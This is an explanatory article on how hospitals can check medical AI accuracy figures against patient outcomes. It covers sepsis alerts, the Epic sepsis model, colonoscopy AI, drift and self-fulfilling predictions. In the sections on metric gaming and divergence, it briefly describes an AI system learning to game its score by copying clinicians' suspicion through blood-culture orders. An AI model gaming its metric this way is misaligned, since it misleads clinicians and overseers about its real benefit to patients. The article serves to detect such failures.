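# Checking deployed medical AI against patient outcomes: how to detect gamed or misleading accuracy figures

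## What accuracy figures and patient outcomes each measure

A medical AI system is software that takes in patient data, such as a scan or blood results, and returns a judgement for clinicians to use, such as a probability of cancer or a warning of infection. Its developer usually cites a reported accuracy, which measures how well the system's outputs match the labels. A label is the answer recorded for each patient, such as a pathologist's diagnosis or a billing code. But patients care about whether they live and recover. An outcome measure, such as the number of deaths within 30 days of admission, tracks this directly, and anyone can compile it without using the system's score.

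The reported accuracy of a hospital's AI system can stay high for years while the hospital's patients do no better than before, or do worse. Most of the methods for detecting this are older than medical AI. Statisticians developed them over decades to monitor hospitals and surgeons.

### The accuracy measures, from one set of counts

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions in a year, 500 of them patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system reads every record and sends a clinician an alert whenever it estimates that a patient's risk of sepsis is above a set threshold.

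| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off an alert (400 of 500, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who did not set off an alert (8,550 of 9,500, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct (400 of 1,350, or about 30%).

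So a developer can truthfully describe the system as 80% sensitive and 90% specific even though about seven in ten of its alerts are false. The hospital has 19 patients without sepsis for every one with it, so false alerts from 10% of the larger group outnumber true alerts from 80% of the smaller one. PPV is even lower where the disease is rarer. With 200 cases instead of 500, and the same sensitivity and specificity, the system would send 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, for a PPV of 14%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a guide to 32 such measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) regard PPV as more clinically relevant than sensitivity. A clinician who receives an alert does not yet know whether the patient has sepsis, and PPV gives the probability that they do.

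All three figures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. The example hospital has 4.75 million such pairs of patients. A system that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1.

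AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so the risks it estimates can still be badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery. The division would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 100 of them turn out to have it. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, it had a strong AUROC of 0.91, but the women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities predicted in total.

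*AI Monitoring*, from the American non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives an example of how AUROC alone can mislead a hospital. A model that predicted which heart-failure patients would soon be readmitted met the usual AUROC standard. The oversight committee then checked how often its high-risk flags were correct and found that most were wrong. Staff who get ten alerts in a week and see one or two of those patients readmitted will soon stop reading the alerts.

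Net benefit is the best candidate for a formula that would close the gap between accuracy and outcomes, but it doesn't count recoveries either. It subtracts false alerts from true ones after weighting the false alerts by the harm they do. Suppose the sepsis system alerts at a 10% risk, which amounts to accepting nine false alerts for each true one. Its 950 false alerts then offset about 106 of its 400 true ones, leaving 294. Alerting on every patient would give a negative total and alerting on none would give zero, so the system beats both. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of this kind because, in their view, no amount of discrimination or calibration can establish that a model should be used. The weight of one-ninth is a judgement, made in advance, about how much good treatment does and how much harm needless treatment does.

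### From an alert to a recovery

The sepsis system can save a life only if its output is right, a clinician notices it, and the clinician then does something that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The treatment must also work well enough to change how the patient fares. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests described this chain long before hospitals used AI systems. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* lists three determinants of the health benefit from a test that works by improving decisions: its accuracy, the change in management it brings about, and the effectiveness of that management. Every measure computed from the table above is a measure of accuracy.

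Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians read 300 of the 400 true alerts. Half of those patients were already on antibiotics, so the alerts speed up treatment for the other 150. If earlier treatment saves one in 25 of them, the system saves six lives a year. At a second hospital, where the system sends the same alerts but staff ignore them, it saves nobody, even though its sensitivity is still 80%.

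The 950 false alerts also lead to needless antibiotics and blood tests, and they take staff time away from other patients. The sensitivity figure does not reflect any of these effects.

An accurate test can fail to improve patients' health at any step between the test result and the outcome. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate but may do patients no good because no effective treatment exists. Even faster treatment may not measurably improve outcomes. In a study of AI in emergency cardiac care by Liu and colleagues, patients who needed a blocked heart artery reopened got treatment sooner once the hospital had the system, but their combined rate of death, heart-failure admission and further heart attacks did not significantly improve over the following year. According to *Health technology assessment of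 diagnostic tests*, a review of methods guidance from agencies that advise health services on which tests to pay for, these agencies agree that evidence of accuracy is insufficient on its own, and that a test must also change how clinicians manage patients in a way that improves health.

### How many authorised devices have outcome evidence

Very few AI medical devices have public evidence on patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The reviewers could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from enrolment. Twelve of the 34 had results posted in the trial registry. Three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was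 patient-centred, a category that included death, major illness, hospital admission, daily functioning and quality of life. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and three measured workflow or length of stay. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective trial, so the scarcity is not surprising.

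The reviewers searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, using automated queries that combined device and manufacturer names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also scraped trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and searched PubMed for papers that cited them.

The second step is probably the weakest. Some summaries were not accessible in full, and a trial that a university began after the FDA had cleared the device would be unlikely to appear on the FDA's page. The reviewers also acknowledge that they could not see manufacturers' unpublished studies, did not search systematically for unregistered ones, and had no comparison group of devices without AI. Their own table lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. They also did not sort the devices by how much each one influences treatment, so the 1,357 presumably include tools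 for which a mortality trial would make little sense. There may therefore be more outcome trials than the three the reviewers found. Still, if their search had missed nine in ten, the true share would be around 2%.

An earlier count supports the same conclusion. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and lists six with data from a randomised trial. Of the 305 devices whose makers disclosed how they had collected their data, 252 relied on retrospective data alone.

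A lack of evidence that an AI system helps patients does not show that it harms them, and outcome studies are possible. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, the systematic review that reports the cardiac study by Liu and colleagues, also describes a study by Hinson and colleagues in which deaths fell after a hospital introduced an AI system. The review concludes that the evidence is still too limited to say that such systems consistently help patients in emergency departments.

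### Goodhart's law and metric gaming

The field also rewards accuracy. In a 2026 letter to *Nature Medicine*, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Is AI actually improving care outcomes?*, the computer scientists Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argue that research funding may favour novelty and performance metrics over rigorous tests of clinical impact. When a number brings in funding and sales, developers are under pressure to raise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in 1997, gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

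Metric gaming means raising a measured score by means that do not improve what the score stands for. The sepsis counts show how little effort it can take:

- Alert on every patient, and sensitivity rises to 100%, with 9,500 false alerts.
- Alert on nobody, and the share of patients whom the system classifies correctly rises from 89.5% to 95%.
- Alert only on the few patients already in obvious septic shock, and PPV approaches 100%, though the alerts tell clinicians nothing new.
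- Add several thousand healthy day-surgery patients to the test data, and both specificity and AUROC go up, because those patients are easy to rank below the sick ones.

A person can do any of these on purpose. Training can also produce something similar without anyone intending it, because it adjusts the system towards whatever raises its score. For example, doctors order a blood culture test when they already suspect sepsis. If the records include that order, the system may learn to rely on it and score well by repeating the doctor's suspicion.

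### Why accuracy and outcomes diverge

When reported accuracy holds up and outcomes do not, gaming is one suspicion among several. A later link in the chain may simply have broken, with alerts that nobody reads or a treatment that does not work. The other explanations are these:

- The label is poor, or is a proxy for something else. A system can match billing codes closely and still miss the patients whom nobody coded.
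- Drift has set in: a change over time in patients, records or practice that alters how well the system performs. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, cite a model for predicting which emergency patients would need admission. It got worse when COVID-19 changed its inputs, among them breathing rate and how people arrived at hospital. A score from before such a change no longer describes the system.
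- The prediction prompts treatment that changes the outcome (performativity), so that a patient whom an alert saved may go down in the data as a false alarm.
- The patients have changed. Sicker people arrive and more of them die, however well the system and the staff perform, which is why analysts compare deaths with the number to expect given how ill patients were on arrival.
- Chance has moved the count.
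- People have gamed the score, for example by leaving difficult wards out of the evaluation.
- The system has learned to game it, as with the blood cultures.

The divergence alone does not show which of these applies. Suppose the example hospital reports a sensitivity of 80% two years running, while deaths among its 500 sepsis patients rise from 100 to 115. A hard winter could have brought in older patients. Coders could have begun to record sepsis only in severe cases, making this year's 500 patients sicker than last year's. Staff could have stopped reading the alerts, or a manager could have left the wards where the system does badly out of the evaluation. With about 100 deaths a year, chance alone often shifts the count by nine or ten in either direction, which is more than the six lives the system was supposed to save.

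Even when accuracy is known to have fallen, the cause still has to be found. Feng and colleagues point out that the same drop can come from a new mix of patients or from a changed relation between the patients' data and the disease, and that the two need different remedies. They recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool in hospital quality improvement, on which the investigating team lists every possible cause by category. Gaming belongs on that diagram alongside the innocent causes. It can leave statistical traces, but these do not include a rise in deaths.

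## How accuracy can be overstated without anyone cheating

A developer can calculate an accuracy figure honestly and still overstate how much patients will benefit. One well-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. The model is a regression formula that turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

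### Predictions that arrive after treatment

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked Epic's figure on 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis, defined by public surveillance criteria or by diagnosis codes plus signs of inflammation and organ failure, occurred in 2,552 admissions. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 admissions but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 admissions flagged. This is the study's closest approximation to the number of patients the model could have helped.

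Much of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from how each team labelled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it. (A system that uses the cost of care as its label for medical need has a similar flaw.) The two teams disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but Singh does not say that Epic got its analysis wrong.

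The model's inputs added to the problem because they included antibiotic orders, which reveal a doctor's suspicion just as blood culture orders do. Researchers call it label leakage when information that reveals the answer gets into the predictions they are scoring.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on late predictions. The study covered 77,582 admissions to the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It measured the model's accuracy three times, each time on a shorter stretch of the patient's stay, using the highest score the model gave the patient during that stretch. The shortest stretch ended when the patient met the criteria for sepsis or when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, whichever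 came first.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The situation in the last row is also typical, since in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered at least one of the four items before the patient met the criteria. Blood cultures made the most difference. When the researchers cut off the predictions at the first culture order alone, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the first fluid order.

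Copying doctors may not explain all of the model's lost accuracy, because any model has less data to use early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they used only scores from before the first sign of treatment. That drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the Epic model's drop may come from having less data. Patients whom doctors treated early also had fewer scores from which to take the highest, which may be why the AUROC of Epic's model fell below 0.5. Whatever the reason, Epic's model could not pick out patients with sepsis before their doctors did, which was what hospitals wanted it for.

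In the example hospital with 10,000 admissions, suppose that 300 of the 400 true alerts arrive after treatment has begun. The developer can still report a sensitivity of 80%, but only 100 of the 500 sepsis patients (20%, as in the last row of the table) could benefit from an alert. About 7% of the 1,350 alerts are both correct and in time. If earlier treatment saves one in 25 of those 100 patients, the system saves at most four lives a year, and only if staff read every alert.

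A hospital could have discovered this without knowing anything about the formula, by comparing how soon patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic, and how many died within 30 days, with the alerts on and off. Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran's team cite, compared antibiotic timing and found that antibiotics came no sooner with the model. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

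The same company's model did better in a randomised project at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, where patients got antibiotics faster with it, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and Yasir Tarabichi, one of the investigators, said the pharmacists appreciated them most. The AUROC did not predict the failures elsewhere, and it would not have predicted this success either, because a model that ranks patients poorly may still speed up treatment if its warnings reach someone who would otherwise have heard later.

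### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the clinician's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so it largely passes the test that the first version failed. However, at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis.

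Many hospitals have not moved to the second version. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were using the first. The evidence on the first version has not improved. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for it across 922,754 patients. Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget that the studies in that review mostly concerned its first-generation models.

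The new version's figures also depend heavily on who is in the test. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, with its scores hidden from clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions. But in 68% of these visits the emergency department sent the patient home, and about 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Including them raises the AUROC, as including healthy day-surgery patients would. Among admitted patients, the AUROC was 0.75. It also fell to 0.75 across all patients when the researchers used only scores up to the first lactate order, although stopping at the first blood culture or antibiotic made no difference.

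On Epic's advice, the researchers in the four-system study excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases means that the detected cases made up about 42% of the hospital's total.

A model can predict a label in advance and still warn too late to affect treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the new version's median warning came less than five hours before that point.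 The surveyed clinicians presumably found sepsis easier to spot on paper than on a busy ward, and the model did warn before real clinicians acted, by a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. Still, hospitals should measure lead time from the first treatment order, because a warning doesn't help the patient if the doctor has already ordered treatment, even if it comes before the patient meets the definition.

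Neither of these studies tested whether fewer patients died. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, tries to test this in one health system. The researchers trained a statistical model on about 14 months of earlier admissions. For the four months after clinicians could see the alerts, they used the model to estimate what share of patients would have died without them. The estimate was 1.82%, and 1.21% died.

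That is a third fewer deaths, which seems too many for a sepsis alert to have prevented. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so the alerts would have had to prevent almost all the deaths involving sepsis. The four months ended on 26 December, while the earlier period included a whole winter, and sepsis was less common in the later period. Much of the difference probably comes from patients being less ill in ways the statistical model did not account for. The alerts may also have saved some lives, but this study design can't show how many.

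### More polyps found, but perhaps few cancers prevented

Unlike the sepsis model, which tries to detect a disease that kills patients, AI for colonoscopy gets its score by finding growths, most of which would never have harmed anyone. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, benign growths in the bowel that occasionally turn into cancer. The AI system draws a box around anything in the camera's picture that looks like a polyp. Researchers usually judge it by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

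The adenoma detection rate is a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of what patients care about, here cancers prevented, because it is quicker to collect. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley et al., 2014) supports this choice. It found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer among that doctor's patients in the following years. But those doctors worked without AI. A doctor who finds many adenomas unaided is probably careful in other ways, and may also find more of the dangerous ones. An AI system could raise the detection rate by pointing out small, harmless growths while barely changing cancer risk.

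Trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy suggest that a higher detection rate can overstate how many more dangerous lesions doctors find. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with about 36,000 patients. With AI, the detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. The number of advanced lesions, which are the most likely to become cancer, rose from 0.15 to 0.16 per examination. In 1,000 examinations, doctors using AI would therefore find adenomas in about 80 more people but only about ten more advanced lesions.

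*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan et al., 2023) reports a trial in Spain of 3,213 people with positive stool tests. These people are at higher risk, so a real improvement in finding dangerous lesions should have been easier to see. Doctors found advanced lesions in 34.8% of patients examined with AI and 34.6% of those examined without it.

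None of these trials followed patients for long enough to count cancers. *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* (Halvorsen et al., 2025) instead used a simulation to estimate that, for every 10,000 people screened, AI would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths over ten years and put 635 more people on a schedule of repeat colonoscopies. These figures rest on assumptions about how often the additional adenomas would have turned into cancer, which nobody has measured. A guideline panel writing in the *BMJ* in 2025 weakly recommended against routine use, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way.

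Checking outcomes here means linking colonoscopy records to a cancer registry and comparing how many cancers appear in the years after examinations with and without AI. If the simulation is right, using AI at a hospital that examines 5,000 people a year would prevent five or six cancers over a decade among each year's patients. No single hospital could distinguish that from chance, so the count would have to cover a region or a country.

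### Lost skill in examinations without AI

Every figure above comes from examinations in which doctors had the AI system or took part in a trial of it. A system's score does not cover the examinations that doctors who use AI also do without it. If these doctors come to rely on the boxes and look less carefully for themselves, the harm falls on patients who are not in the evaluation.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) examined whether doctors at four centres in Poland became worse at finding adenomas without AI after they had started using it. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after.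 The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true fall could be small. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The before-and-after design is a weakness because anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no comparison centres that did not use AI in the same months.

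Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in the study's examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Since AI usually raises the rate, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Or the doctors may have become less attentive in every examination, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. The study can't separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although it may be long enough to get into the habit of waiting for the AI's box.

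A hospital can check for this by keeping some AI-free days and tracking each doctor's unaided detection rate over time, alongside that of doctors who have never used the system. The detection rate is a better surrogate here than in the AI trials because the doctors work unaided, as in the work by Corley and colleagues. Counting the cancers that appear after those AI-free examinations would settle the question, but it would take years.

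### Figures that go out of date

A developer usually measures accuracy before regulators approve the system, and hospitals may keep quoting the figure for years. Feng and colleagues noted in 2022 that the FDA required approved algorithms to stay unchanged. This prevents bad updates, but it also means a system can't adapt when its surroundings change. Regulators have since developed plans in which a developer sets out permitted updates in advance.

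An AI system's performance can change because of an update to another company's product. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system that reads mammograms and decides which women to recall for more tests. A software update to the mammography machines subtly altered the images, and the AI system's recall rate tripled even though the system itself had not changed.

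Suppose a screening programme sees 10,000 women and recalls 300, of whom 60 have cancer. After an update like that one, it might recall 900. If about 60 of them still have cancer, the share of recalls that are correct has dropped from 20% to under 7%, and 600 more women without cancer have received a frightening letter. Sensitivity may not have fallen. The programme would notice the problem if it counted recalls and confirmed cancers every week and marked the date of every equipment change on the same chart. It would also need to count cancers found between screenings, because the next update could reduce recalls instead and cause cancers to be missed.

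Drift can also be slow, and a developer who rechecks only the AUROC may never see it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, cites a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse because the rate of injury and its relation to the patients' other data changed over time.

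Suppose a model was well calibrated at first, but now only 70 in 1,000 patients given a 10% risk of kidney injury develop it. A hospital that withholds a useful drug from anyone at 10% or above is now withholding it from people whose true risk is 7%. The hospital can check for this by adding up the model's predicted risks each month and comparing the total with the number of patients who developed the injury.

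How often to check depends on the system and on what is changing around it. Dutta's team found no drift in the second sepsis model in just under six months. Guan and colleagues also describe a study of models that predicted hospital deaths, using 1.83 million patient records from Maryland. The models stayed effective for more than a year after training and then slowly declined. A yearly check might have been enough for those models, but after a change like the mammography update, checking only once a year could leave women facing needless recalls for most of a year.

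## When treatment prompted by a prediction changes the outcome

A medical AI system can change its own accuracy figure, just as equipment updates and new kinds of patient can. Its flags prompt treatment, which alters the outcomes that evaluators later check the flags against. This effect, called performativity, can lower the system's reported accuracy while patients do better, or raise it while they do worse, without anyone gaming the score.

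### Lower accuracy with fewer deaths

Suppose a system flags 1,000 hospital patients as likely to die within 30 days, and 400 of them would die with usual care. If clinicians ignore the flags, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. If they respond with a treatment that halves the risk of death, it prevents 200 of those deaths and the PPV falls to 20%. Someone who saw only the predictions and the deaths would wrongly conclude that the flags had become half as reliable.

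Other accuracy measures fall too. In this table, 100 of the 9,000 patients without a flag die in either case.

| | Clinicians ignore the flags | Clinicians treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 1,000 flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Deaths among the 9,000 not flagged | 100 | 100 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 94% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.79 |

(The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.)

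*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the model flags someone who then takes the drugs and stays uninfected, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the data.

They also simulated the effect on a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They had first presented this simulation in a 2025 *NEJM AI* article on the postmarket surveillance of prediction models. Whenever the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a set probability. If that patient later deteriorated, they erased the deterioration with a second probability, to represent successful treatment. The model stayed the same, but its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as both probabilities approached one. This was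 far worse than guessing because the simulated treatment had removed the bad outcomes from the patients the model ranked highest.

No treatment works every time, so a real model's AUROC would fall less. But a hospital that misread even a moderate fall might switch off a system that was saving lives.

### Higher accuracy with more deaths

The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. Suppose a system labels 100 patients as beyond help. With full care, 60 of them would die, so the prediction of death would be right 60% of the time. If doctors trust the label and withdraw care, 95 die, and the prediction appears to be right 95% of the time. The 35 additional deaths caused by withdrawing care count as correct predictions.

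van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the better outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who gain little and turns away those who would gain most.

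Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast tumours survive at least six months. Without it, patients with slow tumours do just as well, but only 20 of those with fast tumours survive that long. Once the centre follows the model, 20 more patients die within six months. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

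Doctors already use some scores this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is one of several meant to keep doctors from overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't claim that the Manchester score has harmed anyone, but if it had, checking its accuracy might not reveal the harm.

### The conditions for a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove when this can happen. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse under the treatment policy based on it than under the earlier policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. Their proof uses a deliberately simple setting:

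- Patients fall into two groups that differ in one feature, such as tumour growth, and the size of each group stays the same.
- Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group gets the treatment and the other does not.

Care therefore changes for only one of the groups. Suppose the outcome is survival, so treatment goes to patients with the better outlook, and the treatment harms neither group. The model is then certain to be self-fulfilling. If doctors used to treat everyone, and the treatment was helping the patients with the worse outlook, the model is also harmful because those patients no longer get it. Their survival falls, which widens the survival gap that the AUROC reflects.

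The same reasoning applies to the other combinations. A change in AUROC can mean benefit or harm, depending on what doctors did before and whom they treat now.

| Before deployment | After deployment | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treated no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
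| Treated everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treated no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre belongs in the top row, and the hospital that saved 200 lives belongs in the bottom row if none of its patients had the treatment before.

The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so it applies equally to a model that did very well in external validation and one that did badly. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. In some of these cases, the treatment helped one group and harmed the other, a situation the proof does not cover.

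The table is of limited use to a working hospital because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others. The AUROC can also change because the mix of patients has changed, whereas the proof assumes that the mix stays the same. The researchers recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing.

They suggest that a hidden benefit might also help explain low AUROCs, such as the one Wong and colleagues found for Epic's sepsis model. That seems unlikely in Epic's case, because the model would have had to lead to earlier treatment, and Burgin and colleagues found that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with it.

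A further theorem shows that if a model is well calibrated on past data and stays well calibrated once doctors use it, then either nobody's treatment has changed or treatment has changed only for patients whose outcome it does not affect. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because a model that spared patients an ineffective treatment with bad side effects would help them without changing their survival.

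Still, the theorem complicates the monthly comparison of predicted and actual kidney injuries. If 70 patients develop an injury when the model predicted 100, the model may have drifted, or doctors may have used its predictions to prevent 30 injuries. To tell these explanations apart, the hospital also needs to record what treatment the patients got.

Retraining the model on recent records can undo its benefit. In those records, the 1,000 flagged patients died at a rate of 20%, so a new model would give similar patients a 20% risk. If the hospital flags only patients above 30%, the next 1,000 such patients get no flag and no treatment, and deaths return to 400. In the opposite case, the records would show that patients labelled beyond help die 95% of the time, and a retrained model would label similar patients the same way with more confidence. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and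 Krempl, 2026) cites work by Liley and colleagues showing that naive updating of this kind can degrade a model.

Regulators have paid more attention to drift than to this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that the monitoring described in FDA and European Medicines Agency guidance focuses on predictive performance, and they want it to prioritise changes in treatment and in patient outcomes.

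### What would have happened without treatment

To score a system fairly, an evaluator needs to know how many of the flagged patients would have died without the treatment. Statisticians describe each patient as having two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, but the hospital can observe only one of them.

If the treatment kills none of the 1,000 flagged patients in the earlier example, 200 die whether or not they get it, 600 survive either way, and 200 survive only because of it. The 800 survivors therefore include 600 false alarms and 200 correct flags, and nothing in a survivor's record shows which kind they are.

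*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, describes a simple approach, which is to check the predictions only on untreated patients, since no treatment has altered their outcomes. But doctors don't choose those patients at random. Suppose they treat 900 of the 1,000 flagged patients and leave out 100 who look well, of whom ten die. The PPV among the untreated is 10%, but it would be 40% across all flagged patients if none were treated.

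Analysts can correct for this by weighting. Suppose that of 200 patients who look alike in the records, doctors treat 180 and leave 20 untreated, and eight of the 20 die. Each untreated patient stands in for ten of the 200, so about 80 of the 200, or 40%, would have died without treatment. The estimate is fragile because one more death among the 20 would raise it from 80 deaths to 90.

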